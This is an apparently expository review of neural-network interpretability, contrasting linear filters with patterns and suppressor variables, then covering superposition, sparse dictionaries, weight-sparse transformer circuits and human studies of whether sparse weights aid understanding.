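A large weight does not necessarily show what a class looks like. A linear classifier can need a large weight on an input unrelated to the class because that input helps cancel noise in another input.

Suppose the class s is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a classifier receives two inputs,

x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n

where n is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1 (not the exponent of harmonic loss, in this section). On its own, x₂ is useless for guessing the class. But subtracting it from x₁ leaves exactly s, so the best weights are (1, −1) or any positive multiple of them, and a classifier with these weights makes no errors. Someone who read the weights as a picture of the class would wrongly conclude that the classes differ as much in x₂ as in x₁.

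The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which correctly show that the classes differ only in x₁. But they make a worse classifier, because choosing the nearest class mean only checks the sign of x₁, which the noise flips about 16% of the time.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) use nearly the same example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, with a heartbeat as the noise in a brain recording. They distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal, from a pattern, the way the signal shows up in the inputs. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern because it shows where a brain function appears, while a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate needs a good filter.

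### Turning a filter into a pattern

A filter w produces the output ŝ = w·x. Its pattern a describes how much each input rises, on average, when the output rises by one:

a = Σₓw / Var(ŝ)

Here Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, so each entry of a is the covariance between one input and the output, divided by the variance of the output. For several filters, the formula is A = ΣₓWC⁻¹, where the columns of W are the filters, the columns of A are their patterns, and C is the covariance matrix of the outputs.

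In the example, x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the weights (1, −1) gives (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0). Dividing by the output variance, which is 1, gives the pattern (1, 0), consistent with the class means. In a softmax classifier with many classes, only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so it is natural to convert the difference between two class weight vectors into a pattern.

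The weights alone do not determine the pattern. The filter (1, −1) also recovers s perfectly if x₁ = n and x₂ = n − s, where only x₂ contains s, or if x₁ = n + s/2 and x₂ = n − s/2, where both inputs do. As Haufe and colleagues point out, two non-zero weights show only that at least one of the inputs contains the signal.

A pattern's accuracy also depends on the accuracy of the classifier's output. The nearest-mean classifier uses the filter (1, 0), so its output is x₁, which still contains the noise. Its pattern is (1, 0.5), where the entry for x₂ is false. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend checking a classifier's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

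This also shows that sparsity doesn't carry over between a filter and its pattern. The sparse filter (1, 0) has a pattern with no zeros, and the filter (1, −1), which has no zeros, has a sparse pattern.

### How different the two can be

The weight on an uninformative input can be as large as needed to cancel the noise. If x₂ recorded only a tenth of the noise, the best weights would be (1, −10).

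Haufe and colleagues give a less extreme case in which the noise doesn't cancel completely. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the noise in the two inputs has variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the uninformative second input gets twice the weight of the informative first input. Including the second input cuts the error rate from about 7% to 1%.

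They also ran a simulation with 64 inputs in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared in the two left corners, and a much stronger distractor in the two upper corners. They trained logistic regression, the two-class form of softmax with cross-entropy, on 100 such datasets. The table gives the average correlation of its weights with the true signal pattern.

| Training | Correlation of weights with the true pattern |
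|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.44 |
| L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| L2 penalty (like weight decay) | 0.76 |

After conversion to patterns, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99. All the filters had large weights in the upper-right corner, where there was no signal. The L1 penalty made the weights sparse, but they resembled the signal less than weights trained with an L2 penalty did. Haufe and colleagues conclude that sparsity doesn't make a filter interpretable in the sense they want. A researcher who believes the signal appears in only a few inputs should put the L1 penalty on the pattern instead.

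The simulation exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the distractor made up 60% of the data and the signal only 10%. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the filter and the pattern point in the same direction. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) make a similar point in *Learning how to explain neural networks* about noise that is independent across inputs. No choice of weights can subtract such noise, so the shortest weight vector that extracts the signal lies along the signal. But neighbouring pixels in an image are usually correlated, so the filter and the pattern can still differ for images.

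One possible remedy is to whiten the data, i.e. transform the inputs so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variances. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests this on images. Whitening can't be a complete solution, because it mixes the inputs. In the two-input example, the whitening that changes the inputs least gives weights of (0.89, −0.45). The second weight is now justified, since the new second input is proportional to 2n − s and so depends partly on the class, but a reader who took that weight to describe the original x₂ would still be misled.

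### Prototypes that leave the class means

A distance-based classifier can match the filter's accuracy, but not with both of its prototypes on the class means. Its boundary is the line halfway between the two prototypes, so any straight line can be the boundary if the prototypes are mirror images across it. The filter's boundary is the line x₁ = x₂. If the prototype for class 1 stays on its class mean at (1, 0), the one for class −1 must move from its mean at (−1, 0) to (0, 1). Prototypes at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) give the same boundary.

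The exponent in harmonic loss determines whether such a move lowers the loss. The table gives the average loss over the whole noise distribution, computed by numerical integration.

| Prototypes | Errors | Loss, exponent 1 | Loss, exponent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the class means, (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 16% | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Off the means, (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 0% | 0.44 | 0.14 |

With an exponent of 4, the loss is lower for the prototypes that make no errors than for the class means, which misclassify 16% of the inputs, but with an exponent of 1 the class means have the lower loss.

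The harmonic digit model probably involves a similar tradeoff. Choosing the nearest class mean classifies only about 82% of the MNIST test images correctly. The harmonic model did about ten points better, so its weight vectors can't simply be the class means, even though they look like average digits. Subtracting one digit's vector from another's shows the filter that such a model uses to tell the two digits apart.

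### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable. It has no statistical association with the class, but it improves predictions because it is related to an input that has one. The idea goes back at least to 1941, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes that older definitions partly contradict one another. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure changes with age, a model may still need the patient's age to interpret the reading. Lighting can also be a suppressor variable in photographs.

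A suppressor becomes informative once the other input is known. If x₁ is 0.5, either class is possible, but s is 1 if x₂ is −0.5 and −1 if x₂ is 1.5.

Kindermans and colleagues looked for the same effect in VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they estimated the signal in its inputs, subtracted it, and measured how well the remainder still predicted the unit's output. In the first layer, subtracting estimates based on the weights removed some of the information about the output. In higher layers, these estimates removed little more than random directions did, while patterns learned from the data removed much more. This suggests that the weights in those layers largely cancel distractors.

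In a second experiment, Kindermans and colleagues masked patches of an image, starting with those that each method rated most important, and measured how fast the network's confidence fell. The ordinary linear pattern did worse than the weights, but a version with separate patterns for positive and negative outputs, which suits ReLU units, did best.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how popular explanation methods behave on a generalised version of the two-input example. Most assign importance to the suppressor whenever the noise in the two inputs is correlated. These include LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs. The pattern method is one of the few that assign the suppressor exactly zero importance.

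A common check on explanations is to remove an input and see whether the error rate rises. This check wouldn't reveal that x₂ is a suppressor, because ignoring x₂ in the example raises the error rate from 0 to 16%.

Linear patterns work poorly when the class depends on a combination of inputs. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, consider two hidden signals u and v, where the class depends on whether they have the same sign. The inputs are u + n, v − n and n. Both class means are (0, 0, 0), so they don't distinguish the classes, although a non-linear classifier can do so perfectly. *cc-Shapley* makes the general objection that looking at each input alone misses information found only in combinations.

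Gjølbye and colleagues propose PatternLocal, which fits a linear model near one input and converts its weights into a pattern using nearby training examples. In their example, PatternLocal gives the third input feature almost no importance, while LIME, SHAP and the model's gradient give it substantial importance. PatternLocal also did better than the other methods on test images of simple shapes against correlated noise. But it needs enough training data near the input to estimate the pattern.

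### The case for reading weights directly

One defence of weights is that they describe the model, which is sometimes what a reader wants to understand. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares two versions of Shapley values, the method behind SHAP. Both versions reveal the inputs one at a time, in every order, and average how much each one changes the expected output. The interventional version sets an input to its value and leaves the distribution of the unrevealed inputs unchanged. The observational version also updates that distribution based on the revealed value.

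For the input (0.5, −0.5) in the example, the filter's output is 1. The interventional version gives 0.5 to each input, which matches the weights. The observational version gives 0.73 to x₁ and 0.27 to x₂, because x₁ alone makes s = 1 more likely. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* finds that interventional values are better for changing a model's prediction, while observational values recover more of the truly relevant inputs when the model is sparse. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also recommends interventional values for debugging and conditional (observational) ones for measuring how informative an input is.

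Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, offer a more empirical defence. They took resting brain recordings from 38 electrodes in one patient and added an artificial signal to some of them, varying the signal's strength and the number of electrodes that carried it. They then trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose training favours short weight vectors, to detect the signal. The average cosine between the classifier's weights and the true signal was 0.66, or 0.84 after averaging the weights for each electrode. Electrodes without the added signal rarely ranked among the top ten, and none did when the signal was strong, probably because a strong signal lets the classifier separate the two conditions without cancelling the noise.

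They conclude that weights "can, in some cases, be trusted", but admit that it is hard to know whether a given dataset is such a case. They didn't vary the correlations between electrodes, which determine how much a classifier gains from a suppressor. The results are therefore reassuring about strong signals in similar recordings, but provide little evidence about images.

### What a reader can learn from each vector

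A class-mean vector describes the class, and a researcher can compute it without training a classifier. The same is nearly true of the pattern. For a linear classifier trained with squared error and no penalty, Haufe and colleagues show that the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each input with the class label. With two classes, this covariance vector points from one class mean to the other.

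A filter shows which inputs the classifier uses, including those that could make it fail. If the sensor for x₂ broke and recorded unrelated noise of the same size, the filter (1, −1) would make errors 24% of the time, more often than a filter that ignored x₂. The class means don't show this risk because they are zero for x₂.

A classifier's weights don't show why it uses an input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model might use sex to predict job performance, or to remove the influence of sex from another input, such as a test score. *Feature salience* (2026) makes a similar point about watermarks in photographs, which a model may use only to cancel unwanted variation. Telling these cases apart requires the data as well as the weights, even when a sparser weight vector leaves fewer inputs to check.

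## How are features inside the network measured?

A classifier's classes are named, so a researcher knows that a digit model has ten class weight vectors and which digit each belongs to. There is no such list of features for the hidden layers, where a unit may respond to a curve, a texture or several unrelated things, so a researcher has to find the features before measuring them.

Many neurons (hidden units) in image classifiers are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire for both poetry and dice. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes how convenient it would be if each neuron fired for only one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve.

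### More features than dimensions

One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues study it in a toy network whose features they choose themselves. Each input x lists how active each of n features is. The network compresses x into a shorter vector h with m entries, then tries to rebuild x from it:

h = Wx, y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

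Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the weight vector of feature i, the direction in which the network stores that feature. The loss is the squared difference between y and x.

In the smallest case, two features share one hidden dimension, with weights of 1 and −1 and no biases. For the input (0.8, 0), the hidden value h is 0.8 and the outputs before ReLU are 0.8 and −0.8. ReLU turns the −0.8 into 0, so the network reproduces the input exactly. For the input (0.8, 0.8), the two features cancel, so h is 0 and the network outputs 0 for both.

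Superposition therefore works well if features are rarely active together. Suppose each of two features is active with probability p, independently of the other, and has a strength uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when active. Storing them in opposite directions gives an average total loss of p²/3. Storing only one and always guessing the average value for the other gives p/3 − p²/4. At p = 0.1 these losses are 0.003 and 0.031, so storing both is much better. At p = 0.9 they are 0.27 and 0.10, so dropping one is better. The losses are equal at p = 4/7.

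*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains that a network can store up to m features at right angles to one another. If it represents more than m but fewer than n, the stored features have to overlap and the network still drops some features.

### A feature's share of a dimension

The norm ‖Wᵢ‖ shows whether the toy network represents feature i. The network uses the same weights to store a feature and to read it back, so the feature comes back multiplied by ‖Wᵢ‖². The norm should therefore be close to 1 for a feature that the network represents and close to 0 for one that it drops. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found this pattern in toy networks with 1,000 features, where more frequent features tended to have larger norms. The strength of weight decay changed how much superposition the networks used, so this measure depends on more than the loss. An ordinary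 layer does not share weights in this way, so its norms need not be close to 0 or 1.

To measure how much a feature overlaps with the others, let Ŵᵢ be Wᵢ rescaled to length one, and add up (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)² over all the other features j. The sum is 0 if Wᵢ is at right angles to every other weight vector. Elhage and colleagues combine norm and overlap into the feature's share of a dimension:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

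This time the sum includes feature i itself. For the two features in opposite directions, the dot products are 1 and −1, so each feature's share is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The table gives the share for some other arrangements of equally long vectors.

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Two vectors at right angles | 2 | 1 |
| Two opposite vectors | 1 | 1/2 |
| Three vectors in an equilateral triangle | 2 | 2/3 |
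| Five vectors in a regular pentagon | 2 | 2/5 |
| Ten equally spaced vectors | 9 | 9/10 |

The last row applies the formula to classes, using the arrangement of class weight vectors in a fully collapsed ten-class network. The shares cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions. GPT-2 has about 50,000 token vectors in 768 dimensions, so their average share is at most about 0.015, regardless of the loss used to train the model.

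Multiplying all the weights by the same number or rotating the space leaves the shares unchanged. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes a simpler measure from the same work, the number of dimensions divided by the sum of all squared weights. It also gives 1/2 for the two opposite features, because each has a squared length of 1. But doubling both weights would change it to 1/8, so the measure makes sense only if the norms are close to 0 or 1.

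Superposition and polysemantic neurons often occur together, but a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. If two features in a layer with two units lie along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both units respond to both features, even though each feature has its own dimension. Rotating the space by 45 degrees would give each feature its own unit.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to carry over to real networks but are much less certain about the geometry. They know Wᵢ because they chose the features, but applying the formula to a real network requires finding the directions first.

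### Class selectivity

An alternative is to take the units as they are and measure how closely each one follows a class. The class selectivity index of a unit is

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average over the other classes. For a unit that never outputs negative numbers, the index runs from 0, when it responds equally to all classes, to 1, when it responds to only one. A unit with averages of 5 for sevens and 1 for the other digits scores 0.67.

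A unit can be easy to understand and still get a low score. Six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 are animals and four are vehicles. A unit that fired equally for every kind of animal and never for a vehicle would score only 0.29, though "animal" fully describes what it responds to.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) tested whether more selective units matter more to a network, measuring a unit's importance by how much performance drops when the unit is switched off. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Almost all of this correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship.

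Other experiments that switch off units have produced conflicting results. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) mentions a 2019 result in which removing selective units did more harm than removing others. In its own experiments, removing selective units damaged accuracy more in the first epochs of training than later.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether a network can learn to do without selective units, which switching off units in a trained network can't show. They added a term to the training loss that pushed selectivity up or down. On CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting test accuracy, and almost to zero with a drop in accuracy of about 2%. On Tiny ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 by over 2%. Increasing selectivity significantly lowered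 accuracy in every model and dataset they tried.

*Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, notes that those tests used clean images. It found that higher selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks (small changes designed to cause errors), while lower selectivity made them more robust to natural distortions. So the best level of selectivity seems to depend on which of these the network has to withstand, and networks can classify well without units that represent classes.

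### Sparse dictionaries

If single units aren't the right features, a researcher can look for other directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to describe a layer's activations with a dictionary of directions. The dictionary contains many more directions than the layer has dimensions, but a penalty on their activity keeps only a few active at a time. The weights in each direction don't have to be sparse.

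*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) compares three ways to train sparse dictionaries on GPT-2 small. A local dictionary learns to reconstruct the activations of one layer. An end-to-end dictionary learns to preserve the model's final predictions when its output replaces those activations. The third kind learns to preserve both the predictions and the activations of later layers. The dictionaries start with 46,080 directions for a layer with 768 dimensions. All directions have length one, so their norms carry no information.

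The table shows three dictionaries for layer 6. The last column gives the increase in the model's loss when each dictionary's output replaces the original activations.

| Dictionary | Features active per token | Features in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.14 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.14 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.12 |

The numbers of features measure the size of an explanation, and the increase in loss is one measure of its quality. Another is whether a person can tell what each feature responds to. Braun and colleagues estimate this with two language models. One writes a description of a feature from five examples that strongly activate it, and the other uses the description to predict how active the feature is on 20 such examples. More accurate predictions give the feature a higher score.

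They scored about 200 features from each dictionary, comparing the local version with the one that preserves later layers. When the two had about the same number of active features, their scores didn't differ significantly in any of the three layers tested. When they had about the same increase in loss, the local dictionary scored 0.08 lower in layer 2 and 0.10 lower in layer 6, with no significant difference in layer 10.

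In layer 6, both comparisons use the same end-to-end dictionary but different local ones. The local dictionary with 42.8 active features scored about the same as the end-to-end one, and the local dictionary with 69.4 scored 0.10 lower. This suggests that the number of active features affected the score there more than the training loss did. But in layer 10, going from 75 to 163 active features barely changed the score, so sparsity doesn't always improve the descriptions.

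Braun and colleagues call the score imperfect. It uses only examples that strongly activate a feature, so it can't show whether the description also fits weak activations. It also can't show whether fine distinctions between features matter to the model. For example, the local dictionary has separate features for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "killed by", while the other dictionary has fewer, broader features for "by". Both kinds of feature can be easy to describe.

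### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Dictionaries leave the network's weights unchanged. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained small language models on Python code with most weights equal to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero. The zeros come from this constraint rather than from the training loss, which is ordinary cross-entropy.

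In one study, researchers measured interpretability by writing 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15. A circuit consists of nodes, such as neurons, and edges, which are the non-zero weights between them. They fixed every node outside the circuit at its average activation and counted the edges that remained.

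The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on the training data. Part of this gap probably comes from measuring circuit size by the number of edges. If a circuit keeps ten inputs and ten neurons, a dense weight matrix connects them with 100 edges, while a sparse matrix might have only a dozen. The sparse circuit still does the task with those few edges, so the difference is real, but it doesn't show that the nodes of a sparse model are 16 times easier to understand.

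Gao and colleagues likewise call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". They therefore studied three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, though they chose tasks that looked simple. The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and an attention head copies the result to the end of the string.

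A second circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that longer lists would dilute this average and cause errors. They found these errors in both the full sparse model and dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure is much better evidence of understanding a circuit than finding that it has few edges.

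When the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting code. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not yet managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

### Scoring one weight at a time

A weight with a clear role in one circuit may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, test single weights across a sample of text similar to the model's training data. They set a weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to return true exactly where the weight matters.

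A function is scored by removing the weight, then restoring it only where the function is true and, separately, only where it is false. Suppose removing the weight raises the model's loss by 0.0010. Restoring it where the function is true reduces the increase to 0.0001, which recovers 90% of the effect. Restoring it where the function is false reduces the increase only to 0.0008, which recovers 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. A weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true for no more than half of the text. A function that was true at a random half of the positions would score about 0.5.

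They then test each chosen function on text that the language model hasn't seen. In the strictest test, a weight must pass reliably on average across ten new samples. The table gives the percentage of non-zero weights that pass.

| Model | Original text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse story model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
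| Dense story model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The abstract's range of "12 to 31%" doesn't match any of these columns for the two sparse models. The comparison between the two story models is the most informative because they share an architecture. On the original text, the sparse model's rate is less than twice the dense model's, but on the strictest test it is more than six times as high.

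The gap may partly reflect how much each weight affects the loss. Few weights in the dense models have a large effect when removed, perhaps because many weights contribute to the same computation. A function is hard to test if the weight's whole effect is close to the measurement noise, so a failed test doesn't prove that the weight has no clear role. The pass rates also vary by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the functions, although the order of the four models stays the same.

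The result also depends on which tokens a function can read. For one weight in the circuit that closes strings, the best function that reads only the current token scores −0.98, while the best function that can also read the previous eight tokens scores 0.83.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that their functions describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. They also say that most parameters of the sparse models have explanations if the zeros count as explained. This is true almost by construction, because in a model where 99% of the weights are zero, 99% count as explained before anyone has explained any nonzero weight.

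### Splitting a weight matrix into components

In dense models, parameter decomposition is used to look for interpretable parts larger than a single weight. It approximates a weight matrix as a sum of simple components, each of which reads one direction in the layer's input and writes one direction to its output. Only some components are active on each token. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, compare several ways to find these components, using one weight matrix from each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B.

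An intruder test measures interpretability. A language model is given four passages that activate one component and a fifth that activates a different component, and has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.2 on average. The table covers ASPD, a new method that ties each component to a feature of the network's activations, and PD Transcoder, which adapts an earlier method. Both keep an average of 32 components active per token.

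| Method | GPT-2 | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| PD Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| PD Transcoder, also trained to match the original weights | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| PD Transcoder, also trained to tolerate removing inactive components | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

On Gemma, ASPD scores more than twice as high as PD Transcoder with the same number of active components. On Qwen, adding one more term to PD Transcoder's training loss lowers its score from 0.60 to 0.36 or 0.22. The number of active components therefore doesn't measure how recognisable those components are.

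Cao and colleagues also compare two versions of an older method, VPD, that differ only in whether training adjusts the strength of the sparsity loss to reach a target number of active components. They describe this as "adding or removing the sparsity loss", but both versions keep that loss. The intruder scores were 0.34 with the adjustment and 0.37 without it on GPT-2, and 0.20 and 0.22 on Qwen. The adjustment therefore made little difference to the scores, and the comparison doesn't test what would happen without a sparsity loss.

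Another test is whether removing components changes only the feature a researcher wants to change. Cao and colleagues removed the components most responsible for chosen features and measured how much of the resulting change fell on those features, compared with removing random components. When they targeted sets of features on Gemma, the edits were 4.0 times as precise as random ones with PD Transcoder and 1.8 times with ASPD, although ASPD ranked higher in the intruder test. On Qwen, where the two methods have similar intruder scores, the figures were 2.0 for PD Transcoder and 11.1 for ASPD.

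## Do people understand models with sparser weights better?

Sparser weights have helped people predict what a model will do, but there is much less evidence that they help people notice when the model is wrong.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* measures people's ability to predict a model's outputs separately from their ability to fix its errors. Explanation utility is the share of outputs that people predict correctly with an explanation, minus the share they predict correctly without one. Debugging utility is the same difference for the share of errors people fix, which also depends on whether they notice the errors.

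Naming a feature is a third ability. The survey uses a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, to measure how far two people agree about an explanation. If two people give the same label to 80% of features and would agree on 50% by guessing, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. High agreement doesn't prove that the label is right, because both people can make the same mistake.

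### Fitting a sparse final layer

The most direct experiment on sparse class weight vectors comes from Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. They leave a trained network's hidden layers alone and refit only the final layer, using a penalty called the elastic net:

λ(α‖w‖₁ + ½(1 − α)‖w‖₂²)

The L1 term sets some weights to zero, while the squared term makes strongly correlated features enter the model together. Before fitting, Wong and colleagues rescale every feature (here, one entry of the representation) to mean 0 and variance 1, so multiplying a hidden unit's output by ten doesn't change its weight.

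They fit the layer for 100 values of λ, starting at the value where every weight is zero, and keep the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out data is within 5% of the best. On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class are enough for good accuracy, while an ordinary (dense) final layer uses all 2,048.

The next table shows each layer's accuracy with all its features, with only the features that have the largest weights (ten for images, five for text), and with only the remaining features. "Robust" means the network was trained on images altered to cause errors.

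| Task | Dense: all / largest / rest (%) | Sparse: all / largest / rest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0 / 58.5 / 55.2 | 72.2 / 69.8 / 10.8 |
| ImageNet, robust network | 61.2 / 29.0 / 34.7 | 60.0 / 45.8 / 19.8 |
| Ten kinds of place | 83.3 / 83.6 / 81.2 | 77.4 / 77.4 / 10.0 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 91.5 / 53.1 / 91.3 | 90.4 / 90.4 / 50.9 |
| Insulting comments | 72.7 / 50.0 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 75.8 / 50.0 |

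Sparsity lowers accuracy by one to six points in four of these tasks and raises it by four in the last. The film reviews show why reading only the largest weights of a dense layer can mislead. The five features with the largest weights do barely better than chance on their own, and removing them hardly lowers the layer's accuracy. The sparse layer's accuracy comes entirely from its top five features.

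### Predicting what the model will pick

Wong and colleagues tested whether people could use the sparse layer by recruiting workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Each task concerned one ImageNet class, whose name the workers never saw. They saw the weights of five features that the layer uses for that class, and a synthetic image that strongly activates each feature. They then chose which of three photographs best matched these patterns. The right answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for the class.

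The experiment covered 100 classes, with 1,000 tasks for each layer and five workers per task. Workers chose correctly in 63.0% of tasks with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one; guessing would give 33.3%. Both layers belonged to the same robust network and took the same 2,048 features as input.

Hiding the class name was a good decision, because someone who knew that the class was "quill" could just look for a quill, whatever the weights were. Workers also did better with the sparse layer when the photograph the model scored highest belonged to a different class (57% against 31%), so they weren't simply recognising the right object.

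The 27-point gap may have arisen because workers saw too little of the dense layer, not because they couldn't read what they saw. The sparse layer had about 39 features per class, so five of them were a fair sample of what it uses. The dense layer had many more. Wong and colleagues excluded features with less than 5% of the largest weight, but five features chosen at random probably still represented little of the dense layer. In the table above, even the ten largest features of the robust network's dense layer recover less than half of its accuracy. Sparsity still helps by shortening the explanation, since it's impractical to look at 2,048 pictures, but the gap doesn't show that any single weight is easier to understand.

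The experiment also compares only two levels of sparsity. It doesn't show whether ten features per class would be better than 39, or whether the benefit would hold in a standard network, whose synthetic images are harder to read.

### Fewer inputs and the model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) reports four experiments with a total of 3,800 people, also on Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. One version of the model used eight facts about each apartment, and the other used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw it as a black box.

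All participants could see the same eight facts, so the smaller model amounts to a weight vector with six zeros. The two models made the same rounded predictions for the apartments in the test, with one deliberate exception. The comparison is cleaner than most because neither accuracy nor the choice of examples can explain a difference between the groups.

Participants in the first experiment guessed the model's prediction before seeing it. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights made the smallest errors, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had predicted. Those who saw all eight weights made larger errors than the other groups, including people who saw no weights.

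Seeing a model with only two weights didn't change how closely people followed it. On ordinary apartments, participants would have made better estimates by copying the model's predictions, but those who saw two weights strayed from the predictions as much as those who had an eight-feature black box. In the first experiment, the participants who saw two weights did say they had more confidence in the model.

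The researchers tested whether people could catch a mistake by inventing an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so it predicted far too high a price. The table shows how seeing the weights affected people's ability to correct the prediction.

| Experiment | People | Set-up | Effect of seeing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | smaller corrections |
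| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | People first made their own estimates | no significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Two-feature model only; half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | smaller corrections without the warning; no significant difference with it |

Showing people the model's weights made them worse at catching its mistakes. The number of features had no strong effect on this, so the researchers left the eight-feature model out of the fourth experiment.

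Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues favour the explanation that the weights take up people's attention, so they overlook the odd combination of rooms. The effect of the warning fits this explanation. Another possible explanation is that people who can predict the model well fix on its price before making their own estimate. In the first two experiments, participants could see their guess of the model's prediction while making that estimate. But the fourth experiment left out the guess, and people who saw the weights still made smaller corrections.

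The researchers' own work is a partial counterexample. They designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the model's weights and seeing that it would overvalue bathrooms. A short list of weights can therefore help someone who is looking for mistakes, but the participants' task was to price one apartment after another.

The second experiment also happens to be a rough test of scale. The prices and all the weights except the one on the maintenance fee were a tenth of their earlier size, and the results hardly changed.

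These results cover only laypeople, one linear model and inputs with familiar names. Hidden units have no names, so a reader of a sparse final layer must work out what the units represent before the weights are useful.

### Explaining errors in deep networks

Wong and colleagues tested whether people could see why a sparse layer had made a mistake. In the robust network, they found 5,673 misclassified photographs for which setting a single feature to zero would correct the prediction. They showed workers 1,330 of these, each with two synthetic images. One represented the feature that most favoured the true class. The other represented either the feature behind the mistake or a random one.

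Workers said that the feature behind the mistake matched the photograph in 71% of cases, compared with 17% for a random feature. In 60% of cases, they thought it matched better than the feature for the true class. The mistakes therefore often had a visible cause. But the workers didn't have to find the mistakes, and there was no dense layer for comparison, so these results aren't evidence that sparsity helps people detect errors.

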